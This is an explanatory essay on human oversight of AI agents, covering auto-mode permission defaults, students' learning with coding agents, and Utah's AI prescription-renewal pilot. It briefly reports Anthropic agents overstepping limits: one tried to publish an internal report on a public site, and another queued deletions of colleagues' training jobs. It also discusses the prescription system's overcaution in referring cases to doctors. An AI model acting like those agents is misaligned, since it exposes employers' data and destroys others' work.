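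People seem to notice some of these interests more than others. In the permission study, participants declined to share a child's name 65% of the time, but were very comfortable giving the assistant the details of their meetings. The other people in a meeting may not want an agent to pass on what it was about.

Grigorev's loss shows how a private decision can affect other people. He chose to turn off the prompts and had to do the repairs, but his students also lost access to their courses. They hadn't agreed to his settings and probably didn't know about them. If the cloud provider hadn't kept a copy of the database, the students could have lost their course records for good.

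The risk to others is larger when an agent can reach an employer's systems. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked both. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature, but they show how one employee's session could have exposed the company's report or destroyed colleagues' work.

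The risk that other people may lose something is a good reason for limits, but it doesn't mean the user should have to answer more prompts. Mill says that harm to others doesn't always justify interference, and there is little reason to interfere in a way that fails to prevent the harm. Clicking "Allow" a hundred times a day would do little to protect Grigorev's students. Keeping the agent out of the live system would do much more, and so would a separate account for work. An employer can also decide how much review to require for its own data, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

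Mill also suggested that sellers of poisons could be required to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would barely inconvenience an honest buyer but would make misuse much easier to trace. An agent's log likewise takes the user almost no time and can help the people whose data it handles trace misuse. If a friend's messages turn up somewhere they shouldn't, for example, the friend has some chance of finding out how.

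### Who chooses the default?

Most people never weigh any of this, because the product comes with a default setting. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

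There is a good case that the new default respects users. They can change the mode with a keystroke or a menu, and Anthropic said it would leave pinned defaults alone. It also stopped charging Claude Code users on these plans for the extra computation that the check needs. For people who approved prompts without reading them, the new default adds review. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether.

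Feinberg's view also supports auto mode's suspension of very broad permission rules, at least for anyone who didn't realise how much their rule allowed. The suspension is harder to defend to someone who knew exactly what the rule allowed, although they can restore it by switching modes.

Auto mode's few absolute blocks, such as the one on sending secrets outside the organisation, are a reasonable compromise. Such leaks often hurt an employer or a customer, so Mill's principle permits some interference. Users can still go ahead by leaving the mode or running the command themselves. Typing the command is fairly good evidence that the choice is voluntary, and it leaves the check in place for everything else.

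The opposing case is that a default works mainly on people who haven't made a choice. Mill allows any amount of persuasion, but persuasion gives people reasons they can reject, while a default takes effect even if they haven't thought about it. Anthropic gave notice of the change inside the product, but it moved people to auto mode if they hadn't chosen a mode. Those who had chosen another mode might be asked whether they wanted to switch to auto mode. Individual users had a week between the announcement and the change. On the Enterprise plan, auto mode stayed optional at first to give administrators time to review it.

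Anthropic also gains when its agents work for longer without stopping, and it lists longer tasks and higher output among the benefits. Mill doubted that people should be free to give advice they profit from, such as the keeper of a gambling house, but he left the question open. He was firmer about people who sell alcohol and profit from excess, and thought the state could demand guarantees from them. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since a check that catches more dangerous commands also benefits users. But the company produced or commissioned most of the evidence for this, and it notes that the data it published in August is specific to Claude Code. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, but someone who lets a Claude app act on their inbox may have none to restore, so the case for the October change is weaker than the case for the August one.

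Every default steers users, though, and manual approval mostly steers them into the habit of clicking "Allow". Making every new user choose would avoid this, but they would be choosing when they know least about the product. A fairer approach is to pick the setting most users would want if they understood the options. To find out what that is, the company could give a random sample of new users a short, balanced explanation, ask them to choose, and compare them with users who were given auto mode by default. If 90% of the first group chose auto mode and 95% of the second group kept it, the default would be close to what informed people want. If only 60% chose it and 95% still kept it, the default would be keeping about a third of users in a mode they would have turned down.

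## What should teachers require when students use agents?

A teacher asks a beginner to write a program that removes duplicate entries from a list of survey responses, and the student has an agent write it. The agent finishes in a minute, every command it runs is safe, and the program does what the student asked and passes the teacher's tests. That would be a good result at work, but the student may have gained nothing, because the purpose of the exercise was to learn to write the program.

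*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates performance (what people can do during practice) from learning (what they can still do later without help). Either can improve without the other. Remembering a method, noticing an error and correcting it make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. Psychologists call these desirable difficulties, and an agent that does the whole assignment removes them along with the tedious parts.

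### Approving a step and explaining it

A student can approve a step just by deciding that it looks all right, but explaining it requires them to say what it does, why it is there and what would change without it. Suppose the agent proposes a line of code that keeps only one response from each email address. The student can approve this without noticing that the line compares addresses. If the teacher asks what happens when two sisters share an address, the answer will show whether the student understands that the program will delete one sister's response.

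Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how much students understand after working with an agent. They randomly gave each of 54 computer science students one of two tools to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. One was an agent that edited the student's files and showed its changes for the student to accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and offered only short, generic snippets, so the student had to write most of the code. The researchers didn't tell the students that they would be asked questions afterwards.

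The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code, a large effect by the usual convention. Being able to review the agent's edits and read its summaries didn't make up for not writing the code. Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though they may have been less interested to begin with.

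Part of the gap may just be that the agent's users remembered less about code they hadn't typed. They did worse at recognising what was in their program and saying what a piece of it was for, but not clearly worse at predicting the effect of a change. When everyone then extended their program with only the chatbot, the agent's users did slightly better, since they started from better programs. Among students with equal scores on the first task, however, the agent's users did worse. That comparison is a little unreliable, because a student who needed an agent to reach a given score may be weaker than one who reached it by hand, even if both did equally well on the background quiz.

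The most awkward result for teachers is that grading only the games wouldn't have shown which of the agent's users understood less. Weaker students who used the agent built games about as good as those of stronger students, but they still understood less. Among the chatbot's users, students with stronger backgrounds built better games.

### When help reduces learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, a GPT-4-era study of nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, a second with a tutor that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes. Compared with the third group, students who had the chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without AI. Students who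 had the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The tutor's guardrails seem to have prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice produced no visible gain in learning.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 people who could already program, more than half with at least seven years' experience. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could use a chat assistant capable of writing complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster on the tasks and averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz, which the researchers report as a 17% difference. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them.

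The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
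| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people in the first and last rows produced their code in much the same way, but those in the last row then asked questions to check that they understood it. This is encouraging for teachers who would rather require explanations than ban agents. However, the last row has only two people, and they chose to ask those questions themselves, so they may just have been more curious. Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to exaggerate the harm, published the study on its own site as *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026).

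Other trials found similar losses. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 11 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. Fan reports that across the paper's trials, which had 1,222 participants, people who'd had help did about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards. Most of the loss was among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

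The effect is smaller in some studies and absent in others. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short program themselves and produce another with a chatbot, then planted errors in both. On average, people found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and took 20% less time. The paper also cites two experiments, with 15 and 21 people, in which AI made no major difference to comprehension.

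In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gain lasted for those who had used AI to explain things but faded for those who had it write the essay. Students with and without AI spent about the same time studying, so the gain may not carry over to homework, where students can use AI to finish early.

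Choosing a product called a "tutor" isn't enough to avoid the problem. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at an American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online system by 0.90. By contrast, a World Bank trial in Nigeria found gains of nearly two years of learning after six weeks of English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, according to Nairametrics' *Why Nigerian universities are grading AI in the classroom all wrong* (2026). Teachers opened each session with a prompt, stayed to help and ended with a short reflection. The sessions were extra classes after school, so the gain includes the benefit of more teaching.

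The results mostly fit the explanation that students learn only when they, rather than the AI, do the thinking. Fan considers this plausible but unproven, because researchers have randomly assigned the tools but never how much thinking students did with them. More effort also isn't always better. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students who got only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than students who got direct feedback. Novices may need some help before they can explain anything.

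Nearly all these trials used chatbots. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chatbots do, because deciding what to ask a chatbot takes some thought and an agent needs fewer questions. Balepur and colleagues' results fit that prediction, but their study covered only one task in a single session.

### Three ways to run a course

*Combating Harms of Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory programming course at Utah State University with 96 students. In autumn 2025 the course dropped its ban on AI and let students use it as they liked. After each weekly assignment, every student had a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment's grade and the program for 30%, and a student who missed the interview got zero for both.

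The interviewer starts with the code hidden. The student summarises the problem and describes the solution in plain English, then opens the program and goes through it. The interviewer also asks what AI was used for and whether it helped. Students who can say what would happen if their code were changed get top marks for explaining it.

The class averaged 86.6% on the first exam, compared with 84.5% and 84.2% in the two previous years, and 84.7% on the second, compared with 84.9% and 83.0%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Students pasted more of their code than the year before (68% of characters, up from 61%), but spent about as long on their assignments.

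This is outcome data, but it doesn't prove that the interviews worked, because there was no control group and the instructor moved the lectures to video in the same semester. Some earlier students had also probably used AI despite the ban. The results show that a course can allow AI without a visible fall in exam scores. In the end-of-semester survey, 90% of students said the interviews motivated them to understand their code. About a third complained that some assistants were harsher or asked harder questions than others, and one student described an interview that lasted an hour and 20 minutes.

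Interviews also take a lot of staff time. Interviewing 96 students takes 24 hours a week, or just over two hours for each of the 11 assistants. The course has since grown to more than 200 students with the same number of assistants, so each assistant needs at least four and a half hours a week.

In spring 2026, Brown University ran a more open-ended course, Agentic Studio, for about 20 students who had already taken at least one computer science class. Brown's *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026) describes the first project, in which students had an agent write Tetris upside down, with the pieces rising from the bottom. Agents can produce ordinary Tetris in seconds, but their upside-down versions were full of small errors that students had to notice. Students also kept journals about working with agents and defended their decisions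 in code reviews, where the instructors asked what each student had contributed. The instructors told students from the start that the course was an experiment, and Brown has published no measure of what they learned.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Control of Objective Drift in LLM-Assisted Computer Science Education* (Dranias and Whitley, 2026), the teacher has the AI make errors for students to find. Students first write down what the program must do and what the AI may use. While they work, a hidden instruction causes the AI to make an error related to that week's topic. For example, Python numbers the items in a list from zero, but the AI might number them from one, so the program would pick the wrong item. Students know that there will be errors but not where, and the errors don't affect their grades.

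Dranias and Whitley have proposed but not yet run a trial comparing three groups: one that uses AI freely, one that also writes plans, and one that writes plans and faces planted errors. They calculate that with 20 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more out of 100. Most changes in teaching are likely to have smaller effects, so they would learn little from a null result. A related classroom study, *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026), planted security flaws in copies of students' own final projects. The instructor picked the most plausible and instructive flaw to show each student.

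The interview has the best evidence of the three designs, and a teacher in almost any subject could copy it. The interviewer could easily add a planted error by changing one line and asking the student to find the problem.

### Relaxing the limits as students improve

A rule that suits a beginner will waste an advanced student's time. Medical educators have a well-developed way to handle this. In 2005 the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors decide which specific activities to entrust to a trainee, instead of rating the trainee's general competence. His scheme has five levels of supervision, and a teacher could match each level to limits on an agent.

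| Level | A medical trainee | A student with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Watches the teacher use the agent, and writes code without it |
| 2 | Acts with the supervisor in the room | Uses the agent in class, where it can read and explain files but not edit them |
| 3 | Acts alone, with the supervisor close by | Plans the work, lets the agent edit, and explains every assignment |
| 4 | Acts without supervision | Sets the agent's limits, and has an occasional interview |
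| 5 | Supervises others | Reviews how other students use their agents |

The levels apply to each activity separately, so the same trainee might do one procedure alone and need a supervisor in the room for another. Supervisors move a trainee up a level after seeing them do the activity well, preferably more than once and in front of more than one supervisor. They also consider the risk of the task and whether the trainee is reliable, honest about mistakes and willing to ask for help. A student who says "I didn't understand this part, so I took it out" gives the teacher a good reason to trust them with more.

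A few interviews can provide substantial evidence of whether a student understands their code. The Utah template allows three questions about the code. If the interviewer picks three parts of the program at random, a student who can explain only half of it has about a one-in-eight chance of explaining all three. But a student who can explain 90% of the program still has a 27% chance of missing at least one, so it would be unfair to decide after one interview. If the teacher holds two interviews and requires at least five correct answers out of six, the stronger student passes about 89% of the time and the weaker one about 11%.

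Moving students up also saves staff time. In a class of 200, weekly interviews take 50 hours a week. If 80 students reach level 4 and have an interview every fourth week, the average falls to 35 hours a week.

This use of ten Cate's levels is untested. A finished program may show only the agent's skill, a problem mostly absent from medicine, where a supervisor can watch a trainee stitch a wound. Teachers should therefore move students up a level based on their explanations and the errors they find without the agent.

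### The same assignment for a novice and an advanced student

Suppose the list has 400 invented survey responses, and the program should keep only the latest response from each person. The novice is in the fourth week of a first programming course and works at level 2. Before opening the agent, the student writes down in plain English how to tell that two responses came from the same person. The agent can explain loops and error messages, but the student writes the code. An assistant then changes one line so that the program keeps the earliest response instead, and gives the student ten minutes to find the error without help.

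The novice student doesn't need to approve every command. The files are copies and the agent can't reach anything else, so a mistake would waste a few minutes. After a hundred prompts, the student would learn to click "Allow" without thinking, and could bring that approval fatigue to a job where the files are real. Once the student has given five good answers out of six, the agent can start editing, one function at a time.

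The advanced student is in the third year and has reached level 4 for this kind of program. The agent writes the whole program in a copy of the folder, and an automated check reviews its riskier actions. If the teacher interviews the student that week, the questions are about the student's decisions rather than basics such as what a loop does. The teacher asks why the student matched people by email address and date of birth instead of by name, how they tested the program, and what it does with a half-finished response.

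Suppose the assignment also asks for a web page where people can log in and delete their answers, and the third-year student has never built a login system. The student goes back to level 2 for that part, even though they are excellent at everything else, because otherwise the agent would do the only part that was new to them.

### When other people could get hurt

The third-year student then takes a job with a professor who has 400 real responses to a survey about family debt. If the agent identifies duplicates by email address alone and deletes 30 responses from relatives who share an email address, the professor may publish a wrong result. If it uploads the file to an outside service, it may reveal people's debts to a company without their consent.

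Brown University says its students often write code for research projects and community nonprofits. Kathi Fisler, one of the professors behind Brown's course, worries that inexperienced students who use agents for this work have "an opportunity to do real damage".

The professor's duty to the people in the survey requires different safeguards from the duty to the student. A student who can explain every line of the program can still run it on the wrong file, and the student can't accept that risk on behalf of 400 strangers. The professor should decide what the agent can access, within the limits of what the participants agreed to. Here, the agent should probably work on a copy without names, with no permission to change the original and no access to outside services. Before anyone uses the cleaned data, the professor should check how many responses the program removed and read a sample of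 them.

A nonprofit that gets a program from students needs similar protection, and it may have nobody on staff who can read code. The teacher should tell the nonprofit that students wrote the program with an agent, have someone competent review it, and keep the agent out of the nonprofit's live systems. These limits should apply even to a student at level 4. In contrast, a novice working on invented data needs plenty of questions and very few permission prompts.

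### Adults, homework and jobs

Most university students are adults, and how they study is largely their own business. Under soft paternalism, an adult who understands the consequences could hand every assignment to an agent. But other people use grades to judge what a student can do, and students have no right to have the university misrepresent their abilities. This justifies the interview, but it gives much less support to rules about how students prepare for it.

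Students may not know what they are giving up. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that the Turkish students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people who took a course on Claude Code rated their own skills at 3.81 out of 5 afterwards, up from 2.97, but such ratings could rise without much change in skill. But Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, and Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding their code less. For adults, a reasonable compromise is to make the novice limits the default, explain the evidence for them, and let students opt out, though they would still have to pass the interview. Schools can reasonably be firmer with children.

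Rules about homework are also very hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The researchers solved this with screen recordings, which few teachers could or should demand on students' own computers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) tracks a commercial mathematics platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones.

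An interview doesn't depend on what happened at home. A student can ask an agent for practice questions the night before, and if they can then explain the program, the requirement has served its purpose. Memorised answers are a bigger problem, so the interviewer should change a line of the program or alter the task. Many teachers are already moving this way. The Decoder's *The AI coding tutor paradox grows* reports on a survey of 763 computer science educators in 49 countries, in which 68% had changed how they test students, including by adding more supervised exams, oral exams and sessions in which students defend their code.

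Employers will expect graduates to use agents, and a course that bans them leaves students to learn this alone. In *Why the Computer Science Curriculum Shouldn't Include Vibe Coding* (2025), Peter Mawhorter, who teaches computer science labs at Wellesley College, argues that they can, because prompting is fairly easy to pick up, and that class time for the fundamentals is already short. Mawhorter's prediction that AI would slow down the average student's project looks wrong now that agents have improved so much. The argument for teaching fundamentals is stronger, because students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment who knew more about web programming understood the agent's code better, and people who supervise agents for a living will need that understanding.

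Teachers will still have to decide which fundamentals matter, and the answer will change as agents improve. A statistics student may never need to know how the agent drew a chart, but if the course is about choosing the right average, the student should be able to explain why the chart shows the median.

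## What review should come before an agent acts on a patient's care?

A patient whose doctor uses an agent is in much the same position as the 400 people in the professor's survey. Someone else runs the agent, and the patient gets hurt if it goes wrong. Patients also may not know enough to protect themselves. Someone who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for six years may not know that it can affect the kidneys, or that the painkiller they bought last week makes this more likely. Patients rely on their doctor to know these things, and the doctor has a duty to act in their interest.

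The simplest argument for light review is that people may take risks with what belongs to them. That lets a laptop owner decide that approval prompts aren't worth the bother, but it doesn't let a doctor decide the same for a patient, however many prompts are waiting. Patients can choose less review themselves if they understand what nobody will be checking. But few could list the checks a doctor should make before renewing a prescription, so they would struggle to say which ones they were giving up.

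The duty doesn't always require more review, though, because a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting for a doctor's approval can also be harmed.

### The harm of waiting

Utah has tried to deal with both risks. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved an AI system to take part in such decisions.

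The case for the pilot is that it is hard to see a doctor in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The shortage may get worse. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

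Supporters also point to an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. A renewal service could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also skip medicines because they forget or have side effects. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but the obstacles he lists include being unable to afford the medicine, which faster renewals wouldn't solve.

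Whether a review is worthwhile depends partly on the delay it causes, and in medicine much of that burden falls on the patient. Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 prescription renewals, and 20 of them would harm the patient. If doctors review every case and catch half of the harmful ones, they protect 10 people. But if the review takes a week, 5% of patients run out of tablets while they wait, and one in 100 of those comes to harm, the delay hurts five people. The review is still worthwhile. If 20% run out, the delay hurts 20 people and the review does more harm than good.

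An agent could often arrange a short supply of a low-risk medicine, so that the patient can keep taking it while a doctor has a few weeks to review the longer renewal properly. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. A short supply wouldn't suit a medicine that might have become dangerous for the patient since the last prescription, because even a few more days of it could do damage.

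### From the request to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, describes what happens when a patient asks for a renewal.

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds patients' prescription records.
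3. It asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that an AI system generated the renewal and can refer it to a doctor at Doctronic before dispensing anything.

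The system must also pass the case to a doctor if the dose in the records has changed, the information conflicts or the patient may be having a reaction to the medicine. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The system is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician in person or by video.

The list of eligible drugs had about 190 entries, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Restricting the list this way limits the damage any single error can do, much as connecting an agent to only one folder does.

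But the list was less cautious than the office suggested. In its memo, the office wrote that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memo, it proposed requiring recent test results before renewals of chlorthalidone (a diuretic) and several drugs that prevent blood clots, all of which were on the list. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about it. The company has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

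The system also lacks much of what a patient's own doctor would know. A record of dispensed drugs doesn't include kidney function, blood pressure readings or a hospital's instruction to stop taking a drug. Patients can supply some of this, but they may not know it or think to mention it. The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record or a free video appointment, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage these, because a requirement could shut out people who have no regular doctor. That is reasonable for an antihistamine. For a blood thinner, the office wanted stricter checks, with questions about bleeding before every renewal and a doctor's visit at about 90 days.

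### From reviewing every case to reviewing a sample

The agreement gives doctors less to review as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | Which renewals doctors review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | After the system has issued the prescription |
| Three | 5% to 10% | Once a month |

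The signed agreement defines the first threshold by number of patients, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described it in January as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The state has since adopted the prescription count. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

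The new rule is much better. Under the old one, if 240 of the first 250 patients had asked for blood pressure tablets or antidepressants, doctors might have seen only a handful of renewals for blood thinners before the system began issuing them on its own.

Accounts also differ on phase two. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal in that phase after the system issues it. The state repeated this in April, saying the review takes place soon after the prescription goes out.

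Review after an agent acts can still protect the patient, depending on the drug and the delay. If a doctor notices the next morning that a patient's blood pressure tablet no longer suits them, a phone call will usually be enough. But a patient who has restarted a blood thinner just before an operation may need the doctor to step in sooner. The agreement sets no deadline in hours, which matters more for the patient on the blood thinner.

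By phase three, the review is mainly a way to find patterns. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals a month and four of them are dangerous. A 10% sample has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the four, and the doctor then has to recognise it. Over a year the sample would probably reveal that something was wrong, but most of the affected patients would already have taken the tablets.

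Passing phase one does little to rule out rare errors. If doctors review 250 renewals and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous renewals is below about one in 84. After 1,250 clean cases, that limit falls to about one in 420. Both figures assume that the doctors would have noticed any danger. For a drug where a mistake might cause a stroke, a limit of one in 84 is far too weak to justify dropping the review before the drug goes out. Utah requires 250 cases for every group, but the risky groups should need many more than the safe ones.

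The process resembles entrustment in medical training, but unlike a trainee, a model can be replaced or adjusted overnight by the company that owns it. After a major change, the system should therefore return to an earlier phase.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining cases the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

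These percentages are easier to follow as numbers of patients. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows.

| What the system did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither approved | 22 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
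| Passed the case to a doctor | The doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The last row accounts for 31% of the cases the system passed on. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's office describes overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome" and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare the company could tune the system to approve more.

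The company has a financial reason to pass fewer cases to doctors. Becker's Hospital Review reported that it charges $4 per renewal, and a doctor paid $120 an hour would use up that fee in two minutes. The state says its agreements leave a company nothing to gain by passing on fewer cases, but it's hard to see how a contract could fully remove the saving.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and even honest doctors may be slow to conclude that their employer's main product is unsafe. The state has begun an independent review. The review method also inflated the 97% figure, because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had doubts, and one approval was enough. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of the 655 easy approvals if they had reviewed those too.

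*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with one another. The comparison is useful because doctors often disagree about how much information is enough. But agreement can't show that the system gathered the right facts, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information it had collected. If the system never asked about a recent fall, the reviewers wouldn't have known to object.

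A better test would give the same cases to outside doctors who have the patient's full record and haven't seen the AI's recommendation. The state could also slip in invented patients whose answers hide a good reason to refuse, and measure how often the reviewers and the system each catch it.

The safety record so far is reassuring but limited. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic's analyses rated the cases where doctors disagreed with the system as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to mislead the system, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, which matters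 because access is the main argument for the pilot. Getting that evidence would require comparing missed doses and hospital visits between patients in the pilot and similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires someone to reconsider the dose, check for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Without that review, they said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

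The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors outside the board had reviewed the plan before launch, that the system asks the questions the board listed, and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. The reply addresses the risk to patients in April well, but it is weaker on what would happen later, because the board was objecting to a system meant to renew prescriptions without a doctor looking first.

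The board also compared the AI system with a careful doctor handling a renewal, while the state's memo compared it with what often happens in practice, where a covering clinician works through a queue and gives each request limited attention. If that is the real alternative, an AI system that asks eight sets of questions every time might well be safer. But the state concedes in its memo that missing records matter most for patients with long-term illness, and those are the patients the pilot serves.

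Doctors also use an expiring prescription as a reason to see a patient, and may then find an unrelated problem, such as a lump or untreated depression. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised this in a commentary that Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises. Neither comparison includes this benefit. An AI system could renew every prescription correctly and still leave a patient worse off by removing the reason for the visit. The rule that patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals answers much of this concern, provided they can get an appointment.

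Mello also complained that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch, no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own, and no clear answer to who would pay for a mistake. The state, which promised in January to publish the pilot's findings, has since published the five-month results and arranged an outside evaluation. It also listed Mello among its advisers. The American College of Physicians still urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable.

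Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a company gets a system accepted and then changes it substantially without the same scrutiny. Doctronic has said it would like to add more drugs, including some injections, once it has shown that this is safe. Regulators can easily examine a public request to add a drug, but a small adjustment that makes the system refer fewer cases for human review is much harder to notice and could affect more people.

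### First prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system start a treatment. Under a one-year pilot, the company Nolla Health can prescribe creams and gels for mild or moderate acne to adults who answer questions and send photographs of their faces. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a sample of prescriptions every week.

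A first prescription normally needs more care than a renewal, because nobody has yet examined the patient or seen how they respond to the drug. But an acne cream is much less dangerous than a blood thinner, and the system can only choose from treatments that doctors approved in advance. It can't prescribe tablets, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. The amount of review should depend first on the drug and the patient, and then on whether the prescription is new.

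The state has also tightened its rules. Its published standard for pilots that diagnose and treat requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage. To move on, the system must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors and miss none of the conditions that should stop it. A severe adverse event sends every case back to human review, a valuable rule because it makes the relaxation of review reversible.

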